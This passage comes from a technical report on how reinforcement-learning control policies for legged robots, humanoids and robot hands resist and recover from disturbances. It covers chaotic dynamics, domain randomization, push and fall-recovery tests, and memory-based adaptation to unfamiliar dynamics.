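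On the walking task, Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.161. At that rate, a gap of 10⁻⁴ doubles every 4.3 steps and would reach 1 after about 57 steps. In a separate demonstration with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a visibly different run after about 50 steps.

### Whether chaos makes a policy fragile

Young and Pugeault conclude that chaotic policies are not robust. Their definition of robustness requires both consistent behaviour and reliable performance under noise or attack. Chaos rules out consistency, because nobody can measure a walker's state precisely enough to predict its joint angles several hundred steps ahead. How chaos affects performance depends on the rewards the walker receives after paths from nearly identical states have separated.

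A gap of size δ between two trajectories grows to about 1 after roughly ln(1/δ)/λ₁ steps. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the rewards after that point carry a fraction δ^(−ln γ/λ₁) of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, λ₁ = 0.161 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the fraction is 56%. Making the initial gap a million times smaller only reduces it to 24%, so better sensors wouldn't help much. This fraction is the share of the return that could change, but the two returns can be almost equal if both trajectories wander around the same high-reward region.

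On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's trajectories seem to have kept circling within a region of high reward instead of settling at one state. Young and Pugeault also computed a Lyapunov exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative for all three algorithms on these tasks, which means the rewards converged even though the states diverged. In this report's terms, the loop still had a small target set, but its path within that set was unpredictable.

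The reward exponent was positive on all four walker and cheetah tasks. This can happen without a loss of total reward, since two equally good gaits can produce their rewards in a different order. But Young and Pugeault also shifted the start of a SAC walker by varying amounts in one direction and plotted the total reward. The total jumped up and down, and some small shifts lowered it considerably, although the average was high. The totals don't show whether the walker stumbled and then resumed its gait, or left the basin and ended up in another target set.

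*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) later makes a similar distinction between single runs and long-run behaviour, using the logistic map, s(t+1) = m·s(t)(1 − s(t)), as an illustration. With m = 4, a small gap between two starting points doubles at each step on average, so a gap of 10⁻⁴ makes any prediction useless within about 14 steps. Yet from almost every starting point between 0 and 1, s is below 0.1 about 20% of the time in the long run.

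They also prove that nearby starts have similar distributions of returns, provided that the distributions of next states don't move apart too quickly. They acknowledge that this condition fails for a deterministic chaotic system, which is what Young and Pugeault simulated, and argue that noise usually restores it in practice. But adding zero-mean noise to the next state can't restore it, because the distance they use between two distributions is never smaller than the distance between their averages, and such noise leaves the averages unchanged. Chaotic policies therefore still have to be tested for reliability case by case.

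Talele and Byl's walker provides such a test. They compared the policy described above with one trained under random pushes, whose undisturbed gait was also chaotic. In 60% of gait cycles, each walker received a push of 1,000 newtons on the torso for 0.008 seconds, which by itself would change the speed of its 70-kilogram body by about 0.11 metres per second. They calculated from a map of the states each walker could reach that the first walker would fall after about 32 full gait cycles on average, and the one trained under random pushes after about 10,467.

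Two chaotic gaits thus differed by a factor of more than 300 in how long they survived the same pushes. The comparison involves only one policy of each kind, and plots can't strictly distinguish chaos from a very long cycle. Still, a Lyapunov exponent describes how tiny deviations grow, whereas surviving a real push depends on whether it takes the walker out of the basin of attraction. Timing mattered too. In another test of the second walker, with rarer and more varied pushes, excluding those in the first 0.1 seconds of the gait cycle raised the average time to a fall from about 4,900 cycles to about 958,000.

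### Training against chaos

Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the chaos during training. Dreamer V3's model of the environment is random, so repeated predictions from the same state give different futures. They generated three at a time and added the spread between them to the loss that the policy minimizes:

L = L_Dreamer + Σ_t [Var(S_t) + Var(H_t)].

S_t denotes the predicted states at step t, and H_t denotes the model's internal memory in each prediction. The policy is now penalised for actions after which the predictions disagree. The spread of the predictions serves as a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent, which would take a lot of computation to calculate during training.

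They then added random errors to every observation, which none of the policies had encountered in training, and compared the total reward with that of ordinary Dreamer V3:

| Task | Largest exponent, ordinary → modified | Reward without noise, ordinary → modified | Modified version under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 869.5 → 880.5 | Not reported |
| Pole, balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 978.6 → 970.5 | Better |
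| Pole, swing up | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 781.4 → 866.4 | Better |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 973.0 → 961.6 | Similar |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 948.6 → 950.7 | Better |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 646.3 → 698.4 | Better |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 737.7 → 675.2 | Similar |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass. The modified policies did better under noise on four of the six tasks with reported results, but these gains didn't match the changes in the exponent. The standing walker's exponent fell by 61%, the most among those six tasks. Its movements became more consistent, but it collected about as much reward under noise as before. The swing-up policy improved under noise even though its exponent rose.

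With three seeds per task, some of this may be chance. The added term may also help by favouring situations in which the model's predictions agree. A policy that stays in such situations might cope better with noisy observations whether or not its exponent falls.

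## Legged robots and robot hands that recover from pushes, slips and falls

Training with random pushes made Talele and Byl's simulated walker much harder to knock over. Engineers use this and several other methods to enlarge the basin of attraction of policies for physical robots. They train in simulation because a policy needs weeks to years of practice and the robot falls constantly at first. The trained policy must then balance a real robot whose weight, friction and delays differ from those in the simulation.

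### How training widens the basin

In the room with a barrier, the combined state was the agent's cell and the layout. For a robot, it is the body's position and motion, s, and a list p of physical properties such as friction and mass. Each training method widens the basin along a different part of this state.

Domain randomization draws new values of p for different episodes, so training maximizes the average return over many versions of the robot. This widens the basin along p. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used 30 versions of a four-legged robot in training, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and shifting its joints and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. Because training maximizes an average, the policy can still perform poorly on a robot with an unusual combination of properties if that earns slightly more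 reward on the others.

Delays are especially harmful because a late correction can make a wobble worse. Researchers can randomize delays too, but Hwangbo and colleagues instead recorded less than four minutes of joint movements on the real robot and trained a small network to predict each motor's torque, including the effect of delays. When they used either of two simpler motor models in the simulator, the resulting policy shook the real robot's legs violently, and the robot fell before completing a step.

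Random pushes during a training episode put the robot's body into states that the policy would rarely reach by itself, and the policy practises recovering from them for the rest of the episode. This widens the basin of states from which the robot can return to its normal gait, mainly in the speed and tilt of the body. A force that lasts several seconds also resembles a change in the physical parameters p, such as a load hanging on one side.

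Episodes in walking training commonly end when the robot falls, so pushing it during training can't teach it to get up. For that, training has to start from fallen poses. Hwangbo and colleagues dropped the simulated robot from a height of one metre with random orientation and joint angles, waited 1.2 seconds, and started the episode from the resulting pose. This exposes the policy to states far from those in walking, but the getting-up policy took 79 days of simulated time to train, against nine for the walking policy.

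Training on progressively harder terrain widens the range of ground a policy can handle. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) generated hills, steps and stairs from a few adjustable parameters. They scored each terrain by the share of time steps in which the robot moved in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 metres per second. The algorithm kept ten candidate settings for each type of terrain, preferentially copied those that scored between 0.5 and 0.9, and randomly moved some of them to neighbouring values. Most practice therefore took place near the limit of what the policy could already do, and the terrain got harder as the policy improved. A policy trained on terrains drawn uniformly from the same ranges crossed the test terrains much less often.

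The last method deals with the fact that a real robot can't observe most of p. Lee and colleagues first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, with access to the simulator's exact values for the terrain, the friction and the pushes. They then trained a student that received only the command and the robot's own motion and joint readings, including a two-second history. Its loss was

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

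where ā is the teacher's action and a the student's, and l̄ is the teacher's internal summary of the hidden variables and l the student's estimate of it. The student chose the actions during this training, while the teacher supplied the right answer for every state the student reached. This widens the basin around the student's own mistakes, which a recording of the teacher's flawless walking would never include. A student network trained directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, couldn't walk on a slope or cross a step. The Rubik's cube hand and rapid motor adaptation also rely on inferring hidden properties from recent experience.

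### Three ANYmal controllers

Hwangbo and Lee's robot was ANYmal, a dog-sized quadruped with 12 motors. In the 2019 study, the experimenters placed it in nine random fallen poses, including one almost upside down and two in which it lay on its own legs. A limit on joint speed had caused some earlier failures, but after the experimenters relaxed it, the robot got back on its feet all nine times. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 66%. The evidence on pushes is weaker because the experimenters didn't measure how hard a shove the robot could take. A video shows someone repeatedly shoving it during about 40 seconds of walking, and the policy also ran for five minutes without failing.

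Lee and colleagues' 2020 controller walked without cameras, so the robot detected obstacles by bumping into them. When a front foot hit a step 16.8 centimetres high, the robot raised that foot higher on its next swing, to as much as 22.5 centimetres instead of the usual 12.9. Nobody programmed this reflex, although the reward did include a term for lifting the feet above the surrounding ground. The robot could also cross steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load on its back, whereas a conventional controller with the same load did not cross any. The load was 22.7% of the robot's weight and had never been simulated in training.

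The 2020 study also tested pushes, but only in simulation. While the robot walked straight, a sideways force of 50 newtons pushed its body for five seconds. The robot strayed 35.5% less from its intended direction with a controller that had two seconds of memory than with one that had 0.02 seconds.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of the ground from cameras or laser scanners to the policy's inputs. During the student's training, they corrupted the map in various ways and made it almost useless in 10% of episodes, so the student had to learn when to ignore it. In a test on the real robot, they covered its sensors, which disturbed its observations instead of its body. The robot still climbed two steps after bumping into the first, and it landed hard on the way down but didn't fall.

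The new controller and the blind one were tested on single steps, with ten trials at each height. The blind controller's success rate dropped at 20 centimetres, whereas the new one crossed steps reliably up to 30.5 centimetres. Up to that height, most of its few failures were sidesteps around the obstacle. Above 32 centimetres, the robot hesitated to walk forward. When it sidestepped or hesitated, the robot stayed upright but didn't follow the command, so counting only falls would have missed these failures.

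The 2022 controller completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling, with stops to reattach a shoe and change batteries. Four robots running it covered over 1,700 metres underground in a robotics competition, also without a fall. If falls occur at a constant rate per metre, the true rate underground could still be as high as about one fall every 570 metres (95% confidence).

Both studies identify limits to their policies' ability to recover. Lee and colleagues write of their blind robot, "If the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will." Sensors only partly solve this, because an edge can hide the ground behind it. Miki and colleagues report that their policy then acts as if the surface continues, so the robot might step off. Their robot also can't free a leg stuck in a narrow hole, which would require movements very different from walking.

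### A hand that turns a block

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used the same approach for a five-fingered robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block lying on its palm to a given orientation. Each time the block came close enough to the target orientation, the program supplied a new one, until the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations.

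The reward at each step was d(t) − d(t+1), where d is the angle left to the target, plus 5 for each target reached and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. The angle d resembles a Lyapunov function, since training rewards the policy for reducing it. But d doesn't have to fall at every step, and the fingers may have to turn the block away from the target briefly to get a better grip.

The training randomized friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its measured value and masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times theirs. It also added noise to the observations, and a group of "unmodeled effects" that included action delays, slack in the motors and small random forces on the block. To find out which mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained further policies with parts of this left out and ran each ten times on the real hand. The last column below is the share of attempted rotations that succeeded, calculated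 from the individual trials:

| Left out of training | Median rotations in a row | Total in ten trials | Success per rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 188 | 95% |
| Observation noise | 8.5 | 151 | 94% |
| Physics randomization | 2 | 35 | 78% |
| Delays, slack, random forces and similar effects | 2 | 35 | 78% |
| All of it | 0 | 11 | 52% |

With ten trials each, the first two rows are too close to separate, but the gap between them and the rest is large. Training with randomization required much more experience to reach the same performance in simulation, about 100 simulated years compared with about 3 without it.

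Even the best of these policies did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where the median was the maximum of 50 rotations in a row. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downwards, and a policy trained with that joint locked reached a median of 28.5. Other failures came from details that the simulator lacked, such as a screw hole that caught the edge of the block. With a sphere, the hand never completed more than a few rotations in a row.

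### What the controllers return to

A walking ANYmal doesn't have one fixed target. The operator gives it a command c, which the policy receives as part of its observation, so the closed loop is

F_c(s) = f(s, π(s, c)),

and each command has its own target set. In Hwangbo and colleagues' study, c consisted of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The robot's average forward speed settled within 2.2% of the command. Moving a joystick thus retargets the loop without changing a single number in the policy, which is even easier than the small changes in Flint's definition of retargetability.

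A shove can leave ANYmal walking at the commanded velocity but half a metre to the side of its original line, because neither the command nor the reward includes a position. For their obstacle course, Miki and colleagues added a separate program that compared the robot's position with a fixed path and adjusted the commands, so the robot returned to the path as well.

For the hand, the command is a target orientation for the block. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later project on the same task, counts a target as reached when the block is within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of it. A random orientation lies within an angle θ of a given one with probability (θ − sin θ)/π, so about 0.3% of all orientations count as reaching the target. The test replaces the target as soon as the block reaches it, so it measures whether the hand can reach an orientation but not whether it can hold one.

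A velocity command leaves the movement of the legs open, and the other reward terms decide that. Hwangbo and colleagues' reward also penalized joint torque and joint speed. When these penalties were too small, the policy moved unnaturally. When they were large from the start, it learned to stand still, because standing avoids the penalties and any first attempt at walking incurs them. A robot trained that way would presumably answer a shove by coming to a standstill again. They solved the problem by multiplying the penalties by a factor k that began at 0.3 and grew after every training iteration by the rule

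k ← k^0.997,

which gives about 0.52 after 200 iterations and 0.90 after 800. The policy first learned to follow the command and then to do so economically. It ended up with a trot that nobody had specified, with all four feet briefly off the ground at one metre per second but not at low speeds. Its knees were 10 to 15 degrees straighter than the conventional controller's, which reduced the torque it needed. This is the gait the robot resumes after a push.

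Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained 11 gaits and found that each was the best for some combination of terrain, speed and performance measure. Adding one reward term for body pitch was enough to make a quadruped walk on two legs. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, dropped all explicit gait preferences and trained the policy to minimize energy use within the robot's operating limits. The policy used 56% less energy per unit of weight and distance than one trained with a conventional, more complicated reward.

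Some of the convergence can also come from hand-written parts of a controller. Lee and colleagues' policy only adjusted a built-in stepping motion, whose rhythm of 1.25 steps per second for each leg came from an earlier trotting controller. The program switched this rhythm off on a stop command and back on if a push moved the body faster than 0.3 metres per second. The robot therefore started stepping after a hard shove because of a programmed rule, although training determined how it stepped.

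### Pushing humanoids

Humanoid robots are harder to keep upright because they have only two feet and a high centre of mass. Recent studies measure their recovery more systematically, mostly in simulation. They describe a push by its force in newtons, its impulse (force times duration, in newton-seconds), or the sudden change in speed it causes, which equals the impulse divided by the robot's mass.

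*RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, with 0.1-second pushes to the torso from eight directions, running 200 episodes for each force. It counted a recovery if the robot never tilted beyond 45 degrees and stood stably again within 10 seconds. *ADP* (2026) used four directions and raised the push in steps of 0.5 metres per second to find the largest impulse at which the robot still succeeded more than 80% of the time. *iGPC* (2026) pushed a humanoid twice next to a rail and compared a policy that could grab the rail with one that used only its legs, in 512 trials for each range of push. *ADP* and *iGPC* also seem to have run these tests in simulation.

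| Controller | Push | Recovered or did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| *RecoverFormer* | Up to 10 N·s (0.29 m/s) | 100% |
| *RecoverFormer* | 25–30 N·s (0.71–0.86 m/s) | Above 68% |
| *ADP* | 115.5 N·s | Above 80% |
| Legs only, in *iGPC* | 2.0–2.5 m/s | 82% |
| Legs only, in *iGPC* | 2.5–3.0 m/s | 60% |
| *iGPC* student, with rail | 2.0–2.5 m/s | 95% |
| *iGPC* student, with rail | 2.5–3.0 m/s | 83% |

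The results in the table can't be used to rank the controllers, because the robots, pushes and success criteria differ. A robot that leans past 45 degrees and catches itself fails in *RecoverFormer* but passes in *iGPC*, which counts a trial as failed only if the head, torso, pelvis or knees stay in contact with the ground. The trials within *iGPC* were matched, however, and the rail more than halved the falls at both push sizes. The rail is part of f, so adding it widened the basin, but only for a policy able to use it. In the lower range, the student, which relied on sensors, did almost as well as the teacher, which had access to hidden variables. The student fell in 25 of 512 trials and the teacher in 24.

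Recovery times also need careful interpretation. In *RecoverFormer*, the torso's tilt died away within 1 to 1.5 seconds. Peak tilt rose from 7 degrees at 100 newtons to 20 degrees at 250, an increase of almost 2.9 times for 2.5 times the force. The paper nonetheless describes the tilt as growing more slowly than the force and takes this as a sign of learned damping. *ADP* reports a 47.9% shorter average recovery time than AMP, a method that rewards motion resembling recorded examples. Its average assigns a fixed penalty time to every fall, so some of the gain may come from fewer falls rather than faster recovery.

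Pushes are harder to measure on a physical robot. *ADP* includes repeated pushes on hardware, but only as a qualitative demonstration. In *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026), the experimenters pushed a real humanoid but couldn't measure the force directly. Instead, they measured how fast the error in the position of the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to step to come to rest, grew at the moment of the push. By this measure, the pushes they compared differed by less than 5%. The robot took an average of 316 milliseconds to become highly stable again when it braced itself with its hands, and 384 milliseconds when it didn't. The robot was controlled by a planner, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so these times are only a benchmark for trained policies, but the method of matching pushes would work for either.

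These tests all apply either random pushes or pushes of fixed sizes and directions, whereas adversarial tests of quadrupeds search for the most harmful disturbance.

### Getting up again

Getting up is harder to train than walking. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) points out that the motion isn't periodic, that the robot has to work out which parts of its body should touch the ground and in what order, and that suitable rewards are hard to write. It splits training into two stages. The first discovers a way of getting up, and the second turns it into a motion that a real robot can perform. A physical G1 then got up from its back and its front on six kinds of terrain.

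*HiFAR* (2025) gives the clearest hardware success rate. Its robot got up in all 20 trials from its back and all 20 from its front. For those two kinds of starting pose, the 95% interval from all 40 trials together extends down to 91%. The robot also recovered when people pushed or hit it as it was getting up, but these were demonstrations, not repeated trials with measured forces.

Simulation allows far more trials and more varied poses. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a Unitree H1-2 started from squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying positions, and 93.4% of 10,000 attempts ended upright, after 5 seconds on average. In most of the failures, the robot didn't fall again but got stuck in a position held by its own contacts with the ground, and the episode ended before it could finish standing up. These positions behave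 like additional target sets, similar to the cell behind the barrier in the room, although a longer episode might have freed some of the robots.

A change in the dynamics reveals the limits more sharply. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares two controllers that had to stand up in simulation while carrying a load. FIRM, the paper's own policy, learned partly from demonstrations, and HoST learned from scratch by reinforcement learning:

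| Load | HoST | FIRM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 12 kg | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| 15 kg | 35.6% | 60.2% |
| 20 kg | 5.0% | 21.2% |

The two are about equal at 10 kilograms, so a test that stopped there would not have shown the difference. Obstacles can also shrink the basin. A robot lying under a table has to make room for itself before it can rise, while keeping enough support to push against. *ROOF* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from getting up in the open.

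### Hands that cope with interference

*RobustDexGrasp* (2025) tested a real robot hand by placing a 250-gram weight at a random spot on the object to be grasped. The added weight lowered the policy's success rate from 92% to 84%, and an older method's from 61% to 48%. The paper attributes the smaller drop partly to the policy adjusting its grip when the object slips, but a firmer initial grip could also explain the difference.

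In *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026), someone pushed a real robot arm aside as it approached a spray bottle, and the arm returned and picked the bottle up. In another run, the arm tried again after a disturbance moved the object. These are single examples without a success rate. In tests on 26 everyday items, the hand consistently failed with four: a flat plate, a thin screwdriver, a small chess piece and a slippery metal sheet.

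*HiFun* (2026) reports 18 successes in 20 attempts to retrieve a tool while an external force disturbed the hand (95% interval 68% to 99%). After a collision knocked the object out of the thumb's grip, the controller went back to an earlier point in its reference motion and corrected the fingers from there. The arm stayed fixed, so the hand recovered using only its fingers.

Damage to the hand is a change in p. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) tests one grasping policy on many combinations of arm and hand, with one finger joint stuck from the start of the episode. Success fell from 89.0% to 81.7% on combinations used in training and from 51.2% to 45.5% on new ones. Training with stuck joints reduced the loss on training combinations from 7.3 to 5.1 percentage points. But it also lowered success on new combinations, another kind of disturbance, to 34.8%, so the developers left stuck joints out of the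 final version's training.

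## Policies with memory that adapt to unfamiliar dynamics

Domain randomization trains one policy for many versions of a robot. A policy that receives only the current observation must respond to it the same way in every version, even when the versions require different actions.

Suppose an agent has to reach the right-hand end of the top row of the 5×5 room, and its left and right controls are secretly swapped in half of all episodes. In the fourth cell, it must choose "right" if the controls are normal and "left" if they are swapped. A table stores only one action for that cell, so from any of the first four cells it fails with either the normal or the swapped controls. A policy that chooses "left" or "right" with equal probability at each step always reaches the end eventually, but from the left-hand end it takes 20 steps on average, compared with 4 for an agent that knows whether the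 controls are swapped.

One bit of memory removes most of these extra steps. The agent presses "right" once and checks whether it moved right. If it didn't, it presses "left" from then on. This way it needs at most 5 steps from any cell under either wiring.

### Recurrent policies: RL²

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained policies to discover such tests without anyone programming them. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, updates it at every step and uses it to choose the next action. Training repeats four steps:

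1. Draw an environment at random and clear the hidden state.
2. Run several episodes in that environment. At each step, give the network the current state, its last action, the last reward and a signal showing whether the episode has ended.
3. Keep the hidden state from one episode to the next.
4. Adjust the network's weights to increase the total reward over all these episodes together.

*RL²*, short for reinforcement learning by reinforcement learning, uses a slow algorithm to adjust the weights of a network that then acts as a fast learning algorithm in each new environment. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. Training includes no separate reward for exploring. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that early exploration is still rewarded because the objective includes the rewards of later episodes.

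In the earlier examples, the reward affected the policy only during training. Here the policy also receives it while running, so the reward function is part of the closed loop.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot-machine problems, in which each arm pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the index, 438.9 compared with 463.7. The same network matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning rather than the memory's capacity.

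They also trained an agent to find a hidden target in small mazes, with two episodes in each maze. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It usually went back to where it had found the target, but occasionally it searched the maze again. When they let it continue for three more episodes, more than it had in training, the average for each rose to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps.

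### Estimating hidden physical parameters: Rapid Motor Adaptation

A walking robot may fall before it completes even one exploratory episode, so Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), a method that adapts within a fraction of a second. They used the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms, and trained in two phases.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies a vector e of 17 numbers that describe the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses them into a vector of eight numbers, z = μ(e). The policy then chooses

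a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z(t)),

where x(t) is the robot's observed state, mainly its joint positions and speeds. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z comes to contain whatever helps the policy choose its actions.

The real robot can't measure e. In the second phase, another network φ learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Its training minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. φ can estimate z because the joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the friction and the motors. During this phase, the simulated robot walks using φ's estimates, which are poor at first, so φ learns from the stumbles its mistakes cause, like the student in Lee and colleagues' method.

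Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, with physical parameters that changed about once a second:

| Information about the dynamics | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True value of z | 76.2% |
| Estimate of z from the last half-second (RMA) | 73.5% |
| None, but trained on the same range of dynamics | 62.4% |
| Estimate of all 17 parameters in e | 56.5% |

The estimate closes 80% of the gap between the policy given no information and the one given the true z. Estimating the physical parameters directly worked worse than estimating nothing, possibly in part because different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movement, which makes them impossible to tell apart. Telling them apart is unnecessary if they require the same action.

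With RMA, the real robot carried up to 12 kilograms, which is its own weight and twice the heaviest payload in training. The success rate was high, although each result comes from at most five trials. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms, but it didn't move forward either, so the heavier load had in effect changed its target set from walking to standing.

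### Long memories for many bodies

A policy can distinguish loads on a familiar robot from half a second of history, but it may need more to control a body it has never encountered. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy gets no description of the body it controls. It uses a transformer, a network that can draw directly on many earlier moments when choosing an action. Its memory can reach back about 18 seconds and, as in *RL²*, isn't cleared when the robot falls and starts again.

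They tested it in simulation on ten existing robot designs that it hadn't encountered in training. The score is the average progress towards a random goal, from 0 to 1. The last column shows TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints:

| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
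| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Transformer given the robot's kinematics, with a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network trained like LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Giving a policy a description of the body didn't make up for a memory of little more than a second. A long memory isn't sufficient either, because the recurrent network could in principle retain information for as long as the transformer but did much worse.

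Liu and colleagues demonstrated that real robots could adapt to changes far outside the training range. After they locked one knee of a four-legged Go2, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked within 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place until it began to swing its thighs widely and walked on the stumps. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the main text, but "tens of seconds" according to a caption. A wheeled robot switched to walking when they locked its wheels and rolled again when they unlocked them. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so such recoveries are possible, but how often they happen is unknown.

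*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) returns to a short memory of 0.4 seconds and a separate estimator, which directly estimates joint limits and the mass of the trunk. A real Go2 robot using this method kept walking with one leg fully locked and, in another test, with a 5-kilogram payload, about a third of its own weight. Policies that didn't adapt failed both tests. In simulation, the method also outperformed a policy that maps the history straight to actions. But its training had covered both kinds of change, including trunk loads of up to 7 kilograms, so the tests don't show how it would cope with a change it hadn't trained on, such as a missing lower leg.

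*PolyMorph* (2026) combines a recurrent memory with a description of how the robot's joints and links are connected. In *DexFormer*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the history-based approach to grasping. They trained a policy on 300 hands, made by varying the dimensions and masses of three standard models, and then tested it on the standard models themselves. Those hands were new to the policy, but much closer to the hands it trained on than a robot on stumps is to the robots LocoFormer trained on.

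### The Rubik's cube hand

The most thorough tests of what a policy's memory does come from OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. They trained the policy in simulation, varying physical parameters over ranges that widened automatically as it improved. The final policy had about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

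For the test on the real hand, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which takes as many moves as solving it. The full sequence required 26 face turns and 17 flips. They ran ten trials for each policy:

| Training | Sensing of the face angles | Average moves completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
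| Widening ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Widening ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Widest ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Widest ranges, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full sequence in two of ten trials, a 95% interval of 3% to 56%. Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each of these conditions, but they didn't measure how much its performance dropped.

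They tested the memory in simulation, with 10,000 trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones about 4. These averages include only trials that reached 50 flips, because trials in the most difficult simulated environments ended early, which would have made the hand seem to speed up.

After the 10th and 30th flips, they made one of three changes:

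- **Wiping the memory.** The next flip took longer, and then the hand sped up again. The delay was smaller than at the start of the trial, and failures remained close to zero, probably because the cube was already in a good position.
- **Changing the dynamics.** They drew new physical parameters but left the hand, the cube and the memory as they were. Flips again slowed and then sped up. This time the hand also failed more often than after a memory wipe.
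- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the beginning.

Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy failed more often under new dynamics because it kept using actions suited to the old ones. That is plausible, but selection could also contribute. Trials that survive ten flips tend to have easy dynamics, and sampling new dynamics reintroduces difficult ones. Selection could also explain some of the decline in failures over time.

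They offer two explanations for the lasting disadvantage after a joint fails. The memory may have "locked-in" information from before the failure, or the policy may just have had less time to learn about the disabled joint. Wiping the memory when the joint fails could separate these explanations. If the later flips improved, the old memory would be the cause.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks to predict physical parameters from the policy's hidden state. At the start of a trial, predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance. A few seconds later, more than 80% were correct. For the cube's mass, only 50–60% were correct, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. These predictions show that the policy's memory contains information about the dynamics, and the slowdown after the memory is wiped shows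 that the policy uses it.

### Memory as part of the state

Write m for the contents of the memory, o for the observation and p for the physical parameters. Each step of the closed loop then has three parts:

a(t) = π(o(t), m(t))

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), p)

m(t+1) = g(m(t), o(t), a(t)),

where g is the rule that updates the memory. In *RL²*, the reward is part of o. The basin of attraction is now a set of combinations (s, m, p), so whether the system recovers can depend on the memory even if the physical state and the dynamics are the same.

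The agent in the corridor checks its controls only once. After that, it can be in any of the first four cells, under either wiring, with either conclusion about the wiring in memory. It reaches the end from the 8 of these 16 combinations in which its conclusion is right. If someone swaps the controls after the check, the agent goes to the left-hand wall and stays there, even though the cell it was in posed no danger. An agent that changes its conclusion whenever a press fails to move it right reaches the end from all 16 combinations.

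RMA's memory contains only the last half-second, so if the load changes, all the old data are gone half a second later, and the robot recovers if it is still in a state where recovery is possible. A recurrent network has no such time limit. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after it had been stuck on a face turn for a while. They suspect, but didn't measure, that several seconds with a nearly stationary cube had displaced what the memory held about flipping it. If they are right, the hand dropped a cube it had been holding safely because its memory held the wrong information. A long run can also push the memory into values that never occurred in training.

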